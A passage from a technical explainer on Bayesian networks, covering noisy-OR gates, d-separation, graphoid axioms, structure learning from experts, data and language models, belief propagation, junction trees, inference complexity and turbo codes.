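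Whether a common effect produces explaining away depends on its probability table. In the alarm's table, the entry for both causes times the entry for neither is 0.965 × 0.001, or about 0.001, and the product of the two entries for one cause alone is 0.95 × 0.30, or 0.285. When the first product is smaller, as it is here, confirming one cause lowers belief in the other. When it is larger, confirming one cause raises belief in the other. That would happen with a vault that opens if two people turn their keys at once and otherwise only, very rarely, because the lock fails. If you find the vault open and learn that one of them turned a key, a failed lock becomes a less likely explanation, and you should be more confident that the other person turned a key too.

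### The noisy-OR table

The 0.965 follows from assuming that a burglary triggers the alarm with probability 0.95, that an earthquake triggers it with probability 0.30, and that each does so independently of the other. When both happen, the alarm stays silent only if neither triggers it, which has probability 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035. The alarm therefore sounds with probability 1 − 0.035 = 0.965.

Pearl calls this pattern a *noisy-OR gate*. It resembles a logical OR, in which any one cause produces the effect, except that each cause can fail. An effect with ten possible causes has a table of 1,024 rows, and the noisy-OR formula fills every row from ten numbers. The detector in Pearl's coin example is the special case in which no cause ever fails.

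Henrion (2013), in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, a reissue of a paper from the 1980s, adds one more number for causes that the model leaves out. For the alarm this is the 0.001, the chance that it sounds for no listed reason. The formula then has to avoid counting the unlisted causes twice:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − p0) × the product, over the causes present, of (1 − pi) / (1 − p0)

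Here p0 is the probability of the effect when no listed cause is present, and pi is its probability when only cause i is present. For the alarm, the formula gives 0.96497, which still rounds to 0.965. A little algebra shows that a noisy-OR table always produces explaining away.

Henrion compared the formula with an expert's direct judgments. A plant pathologist estimated the probability that an apple tree grows too late in the season as 0.1 normally, 0.6 after a warm fall, 0.8 after late pruning and 0.9 after both. The formula gives 0.91 for both. For a symptom of root damage with three possible causes, some of them with several levels, the formula needed 5 numbers instead of 18. The largest difference from the expert's figures was 0.15, which is not negligible, and the formula can't represent causes that reinforce or inhibit each other.

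### Reading independence off the graph

A network's builder states one independence for each variable, and many others follow from these. You could calculate with the tables to find out whether, for example, the radio report has any bearing on the burglary, but Pearl found a rule for answering such questions from the graph alone, called *d-separation* (the d is for "directional").

Follow any path between two variables, ignoring which way the arrows point. At each variable along the way, the arrows meet in one of three patterns:

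- In a *chain*, such as burglary → alarm → Watson's call, the two ends are dependent until you know the middle variable. If Holmes knows for certain that the alarm sounded, Watson's call tells him nothing more about burglars.
- In a *fork*, such as Watson's call ← alarm → Gibbons's call, the same is true. Each call makes the other more likely, but not once you know about the alarm.
- In a *collider*, such as burglary → alarm ← earthquake, it is the other way round. The two ends are independent until you learn about the middle variable or one of its descendants, and then they can become dependent.

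A set of known variables Z *blocks* a path if the path has a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in Z, or a collider that is not in Z and has no descendants in Z. Z d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them.

The only path between the burglary and the radio report is burglary → alarm ← earthquake → radio report. If Holmes has no other evidence, the collider at the alarm blocks this path, and a report of an earthquake doesn't change his belief about a burglary. Once he knows that the alarm sounded, the path is open, and the report should make a burglary seem less likely to him. If he is already sure of the earthquake because he felt the ground shake, the fork at the earthquake blocks the path again, and the report doesn't change his belief about a burglary any further.

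The clause about descendants covers the case in which Holmes has only indirect evidence of the alarm, which is enough to make burglary and earthquake dependent. Suppose he hasn't heard the alarm himself but knows that Mrs. Gibbons called, and that she is ten times as likely to call if it sounded as if it didn't, the same strength her report had in the rules. Her call raises his belief in a burglary from 1 percent to 8.3 percent, and news of an earthquake then lowers it to 2.6 percent.

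Colliders mislead people because choosing whom to study can have the same effect as learning a fact. *Causality and Semantic Separation* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which procrastination and test anxiety are unrelated among students in general, but both lower exam grades. A researcher who looks only at students with low grades will find a connection between the two that doesn't exist among students in general.

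D-separation also implies that if you know the values of a variable's parents, its children and its children's other parents, no other variable in the network can change your belief about it. Pearl calls this group the variable's *Markov blanket*. For the burglary, it consists of the alarm and the earthquake.

### What the rule guarantees

A rule like this could report independences that do not hold or miss some that do. *Soundness* means that it never makes the first error. If Z d-separates X from Y, then X and Y are conditionally independent given Z in every distribution that the graph's product formula can produce. Thomas Verma, Pearl's student, proved this in 1986. *Causal Networks* (Verma and Pearl, 2013), a reissue of a 1988 paper, gives the published proof, which adds the variables one at a time and checks that the rule stays correct after each addition.

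*Completeness* means that the rule finds every independence that the graph guarantees. Geiger and Pearl (2013) proved this in *On the Logic of Causal Models*, another reissue of a 1988 paper. Whenever Z leaves a path open between two variables, they construct a distribution that satisfies everything the graph requires but in which the two variables are dependent given Z. The graph therefore can't guarantee that they are independent given Z.

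They then show that for any graph, a single distribution exists in which all the open paths produce dependence at once. They construct it by drawing from the separate distributions independently and making each variable's value the list of its values in all of them. The pattern of dependence and independence in any network is therefore possible.

Even with both guarantees, variables connected by an open path can be independent in a particular distribution, because two influences cancel or the numbers in a table happen to make them independent. The graph does not show these coincidences. For example, if Holmes's alarm sounded on 29.5 percent of nights with neither a burglary nor an earthquake, the two events would be almost exactly independent even after it sounded.

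Zhang and colleagues found the definition of d-separation unintuitive and looked for an explanation that does not involve probability. In their account, each variable's value is a function of its parents' values and an unobserved influence of its own. They ask whether a change at one node can affect another while the known variables keep their values. They proved that a precise version of this idea is equivalent to d-separation in every graph, and checked the proof by computer.

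### Graphoids, and a conjecture that failed

The third chapter of Pearl's book, *Markov and Bayesian Networks*, begins with Glenn Shafer's remark that probability "is not really about numbers; it is about the structure of reasoning." The chapter then lists axioms for the relation "X is independent of Y given Z" that let you derive new independences from known ones without arithmetic.

I(X, Z, Y) means that once you know Z, learning Y gives you no further information about X. Each of X, Y and Z can stand for several variables. In the last column, "irrelevant" means irrelevant to X given Z.

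| Axiom | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | I(X, Z, Y) implies I(Y, Z, X) | If Y tells you nothing about X, X tells you nothing about Y |
| Decomposition | I(X, Z, YW) implies I(X, Z, Y) | If Y and W together are irrelevant, so is Y alone |
| Weak union | I(X, Z, YW) implies I(X, ZW, Y) | Learning the irrelevant W does not make Y relevant |
| Contraction | I(X, Z, Y) and I(X, ZY, W) imply I(X, Z, YW) | If Y is irrelevant, and W is irrelevant after you learn Y, both were irrelevant to begin with |
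| Intersection | I(X, ZW, Y) and I(X, ZY, W) imply I(X, Z, YW) | If Y adds nothing once you know W, and W adds nothing once you know Y, both are irrelevant |

The statistician Philip Dawid proposed the first four in 1979, and every probability distribution satisfies them. Pearl and Azaria Paz called any relation that satisfies the four a *semi-graphoid* and any that satisfies all five a *graphoid*, because separation in graphs follows the same laws. Intersection can fail when some combinations of values are impossible. If Y and W are the two temperature readings, either one adds nothing once you know the other, yet you may learn a lot from the pair about whether the pond is frozen.

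Verma's soundness proof uses only the first four axioms, so d-separation is sound for any notion of relevance that satisfies them, including some from database theory.

In 1985 Pearl and Paz conjectured that the four axioms are complete, meaning that they are enough to derive every consequence of any list of conditional independences. Geiger and Pearl reported that every valid law known at the time followed from the four. Milan Studený then found one that does not, and by 1989 Pearl and colleagues wrote that a complete finite list probably did not exist. Studený later proved that no such list exists. Studený (2020), in *Contribution of František Matúš to the Research on Conditional Independence*, notes that some restricted kinds of statement do have a complete set of axioms, such as statements about independence without conditioning.

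That left open whether a computer program could decide the question by some other method. Li (2022), in *Undecidability of Network Coding, Conditional Information Inequalities, and Conditional Independence Implication*, proved that no algorithm can always determine correctly whether a list of conditional independences implies another one. Kühne and Yashfe reached the same result at about the same time in *On entropic and almost multilinear representability of matroids* (2022). If you limit how many values each variable can have, the problem becomes decidable, but *On the Complexity of the Conditional Independence Implication Problem With Bounded Cardinalities* (2024) shows that it stays extremely hard even when every variable has only two possible values.

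The four axioms are complete for the list of independences that defines a Bayesian network, because that list has a special form, with one statement for each variable about the variables before it. A program can check d-separation in time proportional to the number of arrows.

Two Bayesian networks together can imply independencies that neither implies alone. Suppose one physician's network is gene → protein → symptom, and a colleague's has arrows from gene and protein to symptom but none between gene and protein. If both are right, it follows by contraction that the gene and the symptom are independent. Li (2024), in *A Pair of Bayesian Network Structures has Undecidable Conditional Independencies*, proves that no algorithm can work out such joint consequences for every pair of networks. Particular pairs, like this one, can still be easy, but no general procedure can do for two networks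 what d-separation does for one.

### What a network cannot express

Many distributions have independences that no single graph can display. For example, if you toss two fair coins and note whether they match, any two of the three facts are independent, but any two together determine the third. A graph with arrows from the coins to the match shows that the coins are independent but does not show the other two independences. If you add the variables in any other order, the graph still shows only one of the three.

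Bayesian networks also have difficulty with feedback. Suppose four people sit in a ring and each can catch a cold only from their two neighbours. Once you know your neighbours' health, the health of the person opposite gives you no more information about whether you have a cold. An undirected graph can represent this for all four people, but a directed graph without cycles cannot, because two of its arrows must point to the same person. Undirected graphs, however, cannot show that a burglary and an earthquake are independent until the alarm sounds.

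A graph also cannot show an independence that holds only for some values of a variable. If the power is off, a burglary makes no difference to Holmes's alarm, but the arrow from burglary to alarm has to stay because a burglary does matter when the power is on. The independence shows up only as repeated numbers in the alarm's probability table.

Pearl and colleagues accepted these limits because the alternatives are impractical. Verma showed that no compact scheme can represent every pattern of independence. Geiger found that a collection of graphs can represent any pattern exactly, but the collection usually has to be exponentially large. A Bayesian network is a compromise that may leave out some independences but never shows one that does not hold, provided the builder's statements are correct. An omission requires extra numbers and computing but does not make the answers wrong.

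### Getting a network from an expert

Henrion gave one of the earliest detailed accounts of building a network of realistic size. The network has about 30 variables and helps an orchardist decide whether to treat an apple tree for a root fungus. The expert knowledge came from a plant pathologist who had advised growers for ten years. Henrion started from the possible disorders and asked what could affect each one and what signs it would produce. The first version of the graph took about a day.

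To estimate a probability, the expert usually gave a phrase, such as "a toss-up" or "unlikely", and then chose a rough figure from a short list running from 0 to 1. Failures of independence helped reveal missing variables. The expert had drawn arrows from the winter weather records both to cold damage in the orchard and to reports of cold damage in the region, but then realised that the two were not independent given the weather records. The network lacked a variable for whether the region had in fact suffered cold damage, which nobody can observe directly. Once the expert added this variable, the independence held.

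Critics of probability had asked how much rough numbers matter, and Henrion looked at this too. In predictions from cause to effect, an error in the probability of the cause shrinks as it passes along each uncertain link. Diagnosis, which reasons from effect to cause, can magnify errors. In one case the weather made regional cold damage 95 percent likely, but nobody had reported any. The expert thought that reports would be missing in only 2.5 percent of years with damage, which brought the probability of damage down to 33 percent. If he had said 10 percent, the probability would have been 67 percent. His estimate mattered this much because the weather and the lack of reports were conflicting evidence.

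In some typical cases, the network's estimate of the fungicide's value was lower than its own expert's. After going through the reasoning, the expert decided that the network was right and his own estimate was too high.

### Getting a network from data

If you know the graph and have enough records, you can fill in the tables by counting. Finding the graph is harder. In 1968, C. K. Chow and C. N. Liu solved the special case of trees, in which each variable has at most one parent. To find the tree that fits the data best, their method calculates the *mutual information* of each pair of variables, which measures how much learning one reduces uncertainty about the other on average. It then links the pairs from strongest to weakest, skipping any link that would close a loop.

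The clinic example from the start of the report is a small test of the method. The mutual information is 0.21 bits between infection and test result, 0.10 between infection and fever, and 0.04 between fever and test result. The method links the first two pairs but not the third, which recovers the structure that generated the table.

The method cannot always determine which way the arrows point. Fever ← infection → test, fever → infection → test and fever ← infection ← test all imply only that fever and test result are independent given infection. They fit any data equally well, however many patients the clinic records. Only the collider, fever → infection ← test, implies a different independence. In general, two graphs imply the same independences exactly when they have the same links and the same colliders between unlinked parents. To choose among such graphs, you need information beyond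 these records, such as knowing that infections come before fevers.

Pearl's 1986 paper also deals with unobserved variables. If a tree with hidden causes explains how the observed variables are related, his method can recover the whole tree, including the hidden nodes, from the dependencies between pairs of observed variables.

### Getting a network from a language model

Researchers have recently used a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, in place of the expert. *BIRD* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) builds on the finding that such models are bad at stating probabilities but reasonably good at identifying what matters. To judge whether a city should build a charging station at a location, for example, BIRD first has the model describe situations that favour each answer and condense them into factors, such as how accessible the place is. The model then rates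 128 random combinations of factor values on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". BIRD converts the ratings to numbers and fits a probability to each factor value. For a new location, the model only has to pick out which factor values the description implies.

If two factors each favour building with probability 0.75, BIRD combines them as 0.75² / (0.75² + 0.25²), or 90 percent. This is Bayes' rule with independent pieces of evidence and a prior of 50 percent, so it is Idiot's Bayes again. With only two outcomes, it avoids the contradictions that arose in MYCIN with three or more diseases. But like MYCIN, it neglects priors, because it treats both answers as equally likely at the start whatever the question.

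The main test measured whether a system could tell which of two facts better supports an outcome, or whether they support it equally. Human judges labeled 350 pairs, and each system gave a probability for each fact without seeing the other. BIRD scored 0.59 on the F1 measure, where 1 is perfect. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, scored 0.29, below the 0.33 for guessing. It reached 0.54 when it could compare the two facts side by side, so its main weakness was giving consistent probabilities to facts it saw separately. The test excluded cases in which BIRD could not match a fact to any factor. On ordinary decisions between two options, BIRD beat step-by-step reasoning by less than two percentage points with Llama 3.1 and lost on two of three benchmarks with the older Llama 2.

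*ANCHOR* (Qiu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses both the unmatched cases and the independence assumption. It has the language model generate many more factors and groups them by theme, so that a new fact is more likely to match one. It then builds two models from the matching factors, Idiot's Bayes and a Bayesian network, and averages their answers. In the network, the language model proposes hidden variables to explain why certain factors go together, much as Henrion's expert did with regional cold damage.

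On the same kind of test with the unmatched cases included, ANCHOR scored 0.606 with a 72-billion-parameter model. BIRD scored 0.421 with that model and 0.526 when Qiu and colleagues forced it to match every fact to some factor. Removing the network lowered ANCHOR's score by 0.09 with the large model but only 0.014 with a smaller one, which is within the variation between runs. The network seems to help, but there is little evidence that it does so reliably.

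Both tests measure agreement with people about which fact counts for more. They don't check whether events given a 70 percent probability happen 70 percent of the time, which a decision maker would want to know. The models used are also much weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026, which may need less help. Qiu and colleagues warn that a language model can invent structure that isn't there, and that a system that seldom answers "unknown" may instead give a confident wrong answer. They recommend that people check the factors and the graph before relying on the result.

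## How evidence spreads through a network

A finished network determines the probability of every variable given any evidence, but the full table of joint probabilities is too big to use for calculating it. Pearl's method, *belief propagation*, works without building that table. Each node stores a few numbers and exchanges short lists of numbers, called *messages*, with the nodes directly linked to it, until every node has its correct updated probability.

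Pearl chose this design partly because he thought people reason this way. Short-term memory is small, yet people read text and recognise scenes quickly and easily, which suggested to him that the mind runs many small steps in parallel. He also wanted users to be able to follow the program's steps, and a step that involves only a disease and its symptom is easy to explain.

### Why local updating looked unsafe

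AI researchers already used this kind of local computation in vision, where the constraints between neighbouring items are firm. Pearl (2013) lists reasons why probabilities looked unsuitable in *A Constraint Propagation Approach to Probabilistic Reasoning*, a reissue of a paper from the 1980s. The number on a link, P(A | B), fixes your belief in A only when B is all you know. Almost any pair of beliefs in A and B is therefore compatible with that number, so comparing the two beliefs cannot reveal an error. It also seemed that the program would have to revise the numbers on the links with every new piece of evidence.

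The most serious worry was circular reasoning. Fire and smoke each make the other more likely. If every rise in belief in one raised belief in the other, a faint smell of smoke could lead to certainty that there was a fire. One researcher, Lowrance, feared that the feedback would instead drive both beliefs to fixed values that later evidence could not change.

### Support from above and support from below

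Pearl's solution records where each belief came from. His example is a murder trial with three suspects, exactly one of whom is the killer. The police have found the weapon with fingerprints on it. The killer (A) was probably the last person to hold the weapon (B), and the last holder's identity affects what the fingerprint laboratory reports (C). The network is the chain A → B → C.

Evidence about B can arrive from above, through A, as the witnesses' testimony does, or from below, through C. Pearl keeps a separate list for each, with one entry per suspect:

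- π(b) = P(B = b | the evidence from above)
- λ(b) = P(the evidence from below | B = b)

The updated belief is their product, BEL(b) = α π(b) λ(b), where α is whatever number makes the entries add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule with π as the prior. Suppose the testimony gives π = (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and a laboratory then reports how well the prints match each suspect:

| | Suspect 1 | Suspect 2 | Suspect 3 |
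|---|---|---|---|
| Support from above (π) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| First laboratory's report | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Belief after the first report | 0.676 | 0.254 | 0.070 |
| Second laboratory's report | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Belief after both reports | 0.516 | 0.323 | 0.161 |

For suspect 1, the product is 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48. The products for the three suspects add up to 0.71, so suspect 1's probability is 0.48 / 0.71 = 0.676. The laboratory's numbers need not add up to 1, because only their ratios matter. The two laboratories work independently, so λ after both reports is their two lists multiplied entry by entry, (0.24, 0.30, 0.45).

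In a tree, a node B with parent A and children E, F and so on needs four formulas:

- λ(b) = the product of the λ messages from B's children
- π(b) = Σ P(b | a) π_B(a), summed over the values of A
- message from B up to A: λ_B(a) = Σ P(b | a) λ(b), summed over the values of B
- message from B down to E: π_E(b) = α π(b) × the product of the λ messages from B's *other* children

The process starts with fixed values of π and λ at certain nodes. The root's π is its prior. An unobserved node without children has a λ of all ones, which leaves every belief unchanged. An observed node's λ is 1 for the observed value and 0 for every other value.

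Pearl continues the trial with different testimony, this time about who the killer is, which gives π(a) = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The last holder was the killer with probability 0.8 and each of the other two suspects with probability 0.1. Before any fingerprint evidence, belief about the last holder is (0.66, 0.17, 0.17). The first laboratory's report raises the probability that suspect 1 was the last holder to 0.738. The message from B (the last holder) up to A (the killer) is (0.75, 0.61, 0.54), a weakened version of the report, since the last holder might not be the killer. Belief that suspect 1 is the killer rises from 0.80 to 0.84.

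Circular reasoning could start here. If B treated the 0.84 as new evidence from A, belief that suspect 1 held the weapon would rise from 0.738 to 0.761 even though nothing new had been learned. Counting the same report twenty times would raise the probability that suspect 1 is the killer to 0.998. The last formula prevents this because the message down to a child leaves out whatever that child sent up. Equivalently, A can divide its belief by the message it received from B and rescale, which here gives back (0.8, 0.1, 0.1).

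The π and λ on any link therefore depend on separate evidence, and a change in one never alters the other. The effect of new evidence passes through the network once and stops at the edges. The conditional probabilities on the links never change. The nodes can update in any order or all at once. If they update all at once, the time needed is proportional to the length of the longest path in the network. A node with n values and m children stores n² + mn + 2n numbers and does 2n² + mn + 2n multiplications per update. The node for the last holder of the weapon, with three suspects and two laboratories, stores 21 numbers and does 30 multiplications per update.

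### Several causes of one effect

In a tree, each node has at most one parent, so the burglary and the earthquake that can set off Holmes's alarm would have to be combined into a single variable. In 1983 Kim and Pearl extended the method to *polytrees*, networks in which a node can have several parents but there is at most one path between any two nodes, ignoring the direction of the arrows.

For the alarm A, with parents B (burglary) and E (earthquake), the formulas become

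BEL(a) = α λ(a) Σ P(a | b, e) π_A(b) π_A(e), summed over b and e

λ_A(b) = Σ π_A(e) Σ λ(a) P(a | b, e), summed over a and then over e

The second formula produces explaining away. Once Holmes knows that the alarm sounded, the message to the burglary node is 0.02 × 0.965 + 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.950 for a burglary and 0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.007 for none. The alarm is 136 times as likely with a burglary as without one, which raises belief in a burglary from 1 percent to the 57.9 percent found earlier from the full table. If the radio then confirms an earthquake, the message changes to 0.965 and 0.30. The ratio is now 3.2, and belief in a burglary falls to 3.1 percent.

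If Holmes knows nothing about the alarm, λ(a) is 1 for both values of a. The inner sum is then 1 for every combination of causes, so the message to the burglary node is (1, 1). Learning of an earthquake therefore does not change the probability of a burglary, as d-separation requires.

A computer that does one step at a time can finish in two sweeps, one to gather the evidence at some node and one to spread it back out. The work grows in proportion to the number of nodes as long as no node has many parents, since computing each message involves every row of a node's table. With a noisy-OR table, the sum becomes a product with one factor per parent, so a symptom with thirty possible causes is easy to handle.

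### What goes wrong with loops

A loop appears when two nodes are connected by more than one path. In a simple example from Pearl's encyclopedia entry, the season influences both whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on, and either the rain or the sprinkler can wet the pavement.

Suppose half the days are in a dry season, with the sprinkler on 80 percent of the time and rain 10 percent of the time. In the rainy season the two figures are swapped. The pavement is wet whenever it rains or the sprinkler is on. Over the whole year, the sprinkler is on 45 percent of the time and it rains 45 percent of the time. The pavement node receives those two figures and combines them as if rain and the sprinkler were independent, which gives a probability of 1 − 0.55 × 0.55, or about 70 percent, for wet pavement. The correct figure is 82 percent in both seasons, and so for the year. The node's figure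 is too low because rain and the sprinkler mostly occur in different seasons, so they overlap less often than they would if they were independent.

Evidence that the pavement is wet passes up through the sprinkler to the season, then down through the rain and back to the pavement, where the formulas treat it as new evidence. Pearl warned that messages could circulate indefinitely and fail to settle on the right answer. His book describes three remedies.

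*Clustering* merges nodes until the loop disappears. Sprinkler and rain become one variable with four values, and the network becomes a chain from season to that pair to pavement. The probability that neither happens is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 in each season, which gives the correct 82 percent. The drawback is that the tables grow quickly. Ten merged yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, and a table linking two such clusters has over a million entries. Pearl also disliked that merging loses the separate concepts, which makes the conclusions harder to explain.

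*Conditioning* resembles the way people reason by cases. The program assumes that the season is dry and runs the messages, then assumes that it is rainy and runs them again. Fixing the season breaks the loop. If the pavement is wet, the sprinkler was on with probability 0.8 / 0.82, or 98 percent, in the dry season and 0.1 / 0.82, or 12 percent, in the rainy one. The program averages these using the probability of each season *given the evidence*, which is still one half here, and gets 55 percent. It has to keep the two runs separate until the end, because averaging the messages along the way would count the season's influence twice, once along each side of the loop. The choice of variable also matters, because fixing the pavement would not break the loop.

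If breaking all the loops takes c yes-or-no variables, conditioning needs 2^c runs, which is about a thousand for ten variables and a billion for thirty. Finding the smallest set of variables that breaks every loop is a hard problem, though simple rules of thumb usually come close. *Updating Probabilities in Multiply-Connected Belief Networks* (2013), a reissue of a 1980s paper, recommends the method for networks with few loops and adds that most networks built for practical purposes have loops.

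*Stochastic simulation* gives approximate answers. The program holds the observed variables at their observed values and gives the others arbitrary starting values. It then repeatedly visits each of the others, computes its probabilities from the current values of its Markov blanket, and picks a new value at random from those probabilities. The share of the time that the sprinkler is "on" estimates the probability that it is on. Pearl's paper on the method, *Evidential reasoning using stochastic simulation of causal models* (1987), points out that every scenario generated this way agrees with the evidence.

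The estimates always converge if no combination of values is impossible, but this can take a very long time. Chin and Cooper (1987), in *Bayesian Belief Network Inference Using Simulation*, found that parts of some networks keep the same values for many rounds, and that strengthening the dependencies can make the delay arbitrarily long. For example, if two variables agree 99.9 percent of the time, only one visit in a thousand changes a value, so the simulation can run for a long time with both at "yes" before it samples "no". Chin and Cooper proposed reshaping the network before simulating, for instance by removing nodes or reversing arrows.

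### Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's method

Two statisticians worked out clustering in full generality in the year Pearl's book appeared. Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter (1988), in *Local Computations with Probabilities on Graphical Structures*, gave a method that is exact on every network. With later refinements by Jensen and colleagues, it works like this:

1. Link every two parents that share a child, then ignore the direction of the arrows.
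2. Add links until every loop of four or more nodes has a shortcut across it.
3. Turn each largest group of mutually linked nodes into a cluster. Join the clusters into a tree, called a *junction tree* or *join tree*, so that the clusters containing any given variable are connected to each other.
4. Multiply each of the network's tables into a cluster that contains all its variables.
5. Pass messages along the tree. For each message, a cluster adds up its table over the variables that the neighbouring cluster lacks.

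In the sprinkler network, step 1 links sprinkler and rain, so the clusters are {season, sprinkler, rain} and {sprinkler, rain, pavement}. The first cluster sums over the seasons and passes four probabilities to the second: 0.08 for both sprinkler and rain, 0.37 for the sprinkler alone, 0.37 for rain alone and 0.18 for neither. If the pavement is wet, the second cluster drops the "neither" case and computes the probability that the sprinkler was on as (0.08 + 0.37) / 0.82, or 55 percent, the same result as conditioning.

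Shachter, Andersen and Szolovits (2013), in *Global Conditioning for Probabilistic Inference in Belief Networks*, later proved that Pearl's conditioning is a special case of the junction tree method. The choice between them is mostly between saving memory and saving time, since conditioning recomputes results that the junction tree would store.

Several statisticians commented in print on the paper by Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter. Frank Kelly noted that the method is feasible only if the clusters stay small. The clusters were small in MUNIN, an expert system for nerve and muscle disorders. David Hand suspected that many diagnostic problems better fit a broad, shallow network, where each child has many parents and the clusters are therefore large. Frank Critchley counted 1,161 independent numbers in the 25-node version of MUNIN and worried that naive users would not question an answer as precise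 as 0.78653. He also warned that faster computers tempt people to ask whether a model can be computed instead of whether it is sensible.

### How hard the problem is

The standard measure of how tangled a network is for this purpose is its *treewidth*. This is the number of variables in the largest cluster, minus one, when the clusters for the graph after step 1 are chosen to make the largest as small as possible. A tree has treewidth 1, and the sprinkler network has treewidth 2. A polytree's treewidth is the largest number of parents of any node, and a k-by-k grid of nodes has treewidth k.

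The running time of the junction tree method depends much less on the size of the network than on how densely its parts are connected, which treewidth measures. For n yes-or-no variables and treewidth w, the method takes roughly n × 2^(w+1) steps. With a thousand variables, it takes about two million steps at treewidth 10, which a laptop does in an instant, and over two quintillion at treewidth 50.

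Inference is *NP-hard*, so no method can be fast on every network unless many other hard problems also have fast solutions. Pearl's encyclopedia entry explains that inference includes the satisfiability problem, which asks whether any assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. We can turn a formula into a network by making each of its n variables a fair coin and adding nodes that compute its ANDs, ORs and NOTs, ending with one for the whole formula. The formula is satisfiable exactly when the last node has a probability above zero of being true. That probability times 2^n is the number of satisfying assignments, so exact inference is as hard as counting them, which researchers believe is even harder than finding one.

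Without evidence, ten thousand random cases generated from the network are enough to estimate a probability to within a percentage point or so. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even a crude estimate is NP-hard when there is evidence. To see why, suppose a bell rings if a logical formula is true or a rare, unrelated event happens. The formula has n variables set by fair coin flips, and the rare event has probability 1 in 2^(2n). If you hear the bell and no assignment satisfies the formula, the rare event must have happened. If some assignment does, the formula had a probability of at least 1 in 2^n of being true, so the rare event almost certainly didn't happen. The probability of the rare event given the bell is therefore either 1 or very close to 0, and an estimate within 0.4 of it would settle whether the formula is satisfiable.

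These results are theorems, so no faster chip or cleverer program can get round them unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. In 2010, Johan Kwisthout and colleagues showed that low treewidth is close to necessary, as well as sufficient, for fast inference by a method that must work whatever numbers are in the tables. They assumed that satisfiability takes exponential time, which is unproven and a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

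The results all concern the worst case. A network with high treewidth can be easy if its tables have special structure, and simulation can work well when no dependency is extreme. *A randomized approximation algorithm for probabilistic inference on Bayesian belief networks* (Chavez and Cooper, 1990; online copy 2022) describes a simulation method that calculates limits on its running time in advance, so a user can learn whether a network is difficult before running the simulation.

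### The single best explanation

Sometimes a user wants one explanation that covers all the variables, rather than a separate probability for each. A mechanic, for example, may want to know which set of faults accounts for the symptoms. The *most probable explanation* is the combination of values for all the unobserved variables that has the highest probability given the evidence.

Choosing the most likely value of each variable separately does not always give the most likely combination. Suppose two variables take the values (0, 0) with probability 0.4, (1, 0) with probability 0.3 and (1, 1) with probability 0.3. The first variable is more likely to be 1 (0.6) and the second is more likely to be 0 (0.7). Choosing these values gives (1, 0), which has probability 0.3, but the most likely combination is (0, 0).

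Choosing the most probable state of each variable separately can produce an unlikely overall explanation. *Distributed Revision of Composite Beliefs* (Pearl, 1987) gives the example of a circuit whose output is on only if all three inputs are on. The output is off, and a check shows that input 2 is fine. Before the evidence, input 1 has a 0.45 probability of being faulty and input 3 has 0.4. Given the evidence, these rise to 0.672 and 0.597, so judging each input separately leads to the conclusion that both are faulty. That is the least likely of the three possible explanations, with probability 0.268. A fault in input 1 alone has probability 0.403, and a fault in input 3 alone has 0.328.

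The algorithm for the best explanation is belief propagation with every sum replaced by a maximum. For each value of the node in between, a message gives the probability of the best assignment of values to one side of the network. Each node also records which neighbouring values produced the maximum, so that ties don't lead to a mixture of two different assignments. On polytrees this takes about as long as ordinary updating, and the same methods for handling loops apply.

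Pearl tried the method on a medical network with four diseases and four symptoms. The patient has two of the symptoms. A rare disease, with a prior of 1 percent, could account for both, and so could two common diseases together, with priors of 10 and 20 percent. The two common diseases together are almost nine times as probable as the rare one alone. If the rare disease's prior rises above 8.04 percent, the best explanation switches abruptly to the rare disease. Pearl noted that people, unlike the algorithm, need stronger evidence to abandon an interpretation than they needed to adopt it.

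The best explanation also depends on how finely you describe the possibilities. Suppose that one circuit is at fault with probability 0.6, spread evenly over its ten gates, and another circuit with a single gate is at fault with probability 0.4. Each gate in the first circuit has a probability of only 0.06, so the best explanation is a fault in the second. But a mechanic who replaces whole circuits should replace the first. Pearl therefore recommended including only variables that bear on the evidence and on the decision, and summing over the rest. This is harder to compute, because maxima and sums can't be interchanged. James Park and Adnan Darwiche later proved that the mixed problem is NP-hard even on polytrees, where maximizing alone and summing alone are both easy.

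### Running the messages on loops anyway

In 1988 Kelly suggested letting messages circulate around long loops and treating the result as an approximation. Similar schemes had often worked well in statistical physics and in models of communication networks. In the sprinkler example, once the pavement is known to be wet, the belief that the sprinkler was on is 64.5 percent after the first round of messages, then 60.7, then 59.8. It settles at 59.4 percent, while the correct answer is 54.9 percent.

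The most striking success came from engineers who were not thinking about Pearl's work. A noisy radio link corrupts some bits in a message, so the sender adds check bits that let the receiver reconstruct the original. In 1993 Claude Berrou and colleagues introduced *turbo codes*, which add two sets of check bits, the second calculated after shuffling the message. The receiver has a decoder for each set. Each decoder estimates how likely every bit is to be a 1 and passes its estimate to the other, leaving out the information it received from that decoder. They repeat this exchange several times. Turbo codes came closer to the theoretical limit for reliable communication than any earlier practical code, and mobile phone networks adopted them.

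In 1998 Robert McEliece, David MacKay and Jung-Fu Cheng showed that turbo decoding is Pearl's algorithm running on a network full of loops. Each message leaves out what its recipient contributed, as in Pearl's formula for messages to a child. Shuffling the bits probably helps by making most loops long, so that a message comes back only after mixing with much other evidence.

Kevin Murphy, Yair Weiss and Michael Jordan tested the idea on several other networks with loops in 1999. When the messages settled, the answers were usually close to the correct ones, but on a large medical network the messages oscillated without settling. There is still no general guarantee that the method works on networks with loops, and the messages can settle on a wrong answer without any sign of error.

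### Do transformers perform belief propagation?

In *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (2026), Coppola makes the bold claim that the type of neural network behind today's language models is a Bayesian network. A transformer treats a text as a row of positions, each with a list of numbers. In every layer, an *attention* step brings numbers to each position from other positions, and a *feed-forward* step then transforms the numbers at each position separately. Coppola equates attention with gathering messages and the feed-forward step with updating a belief.

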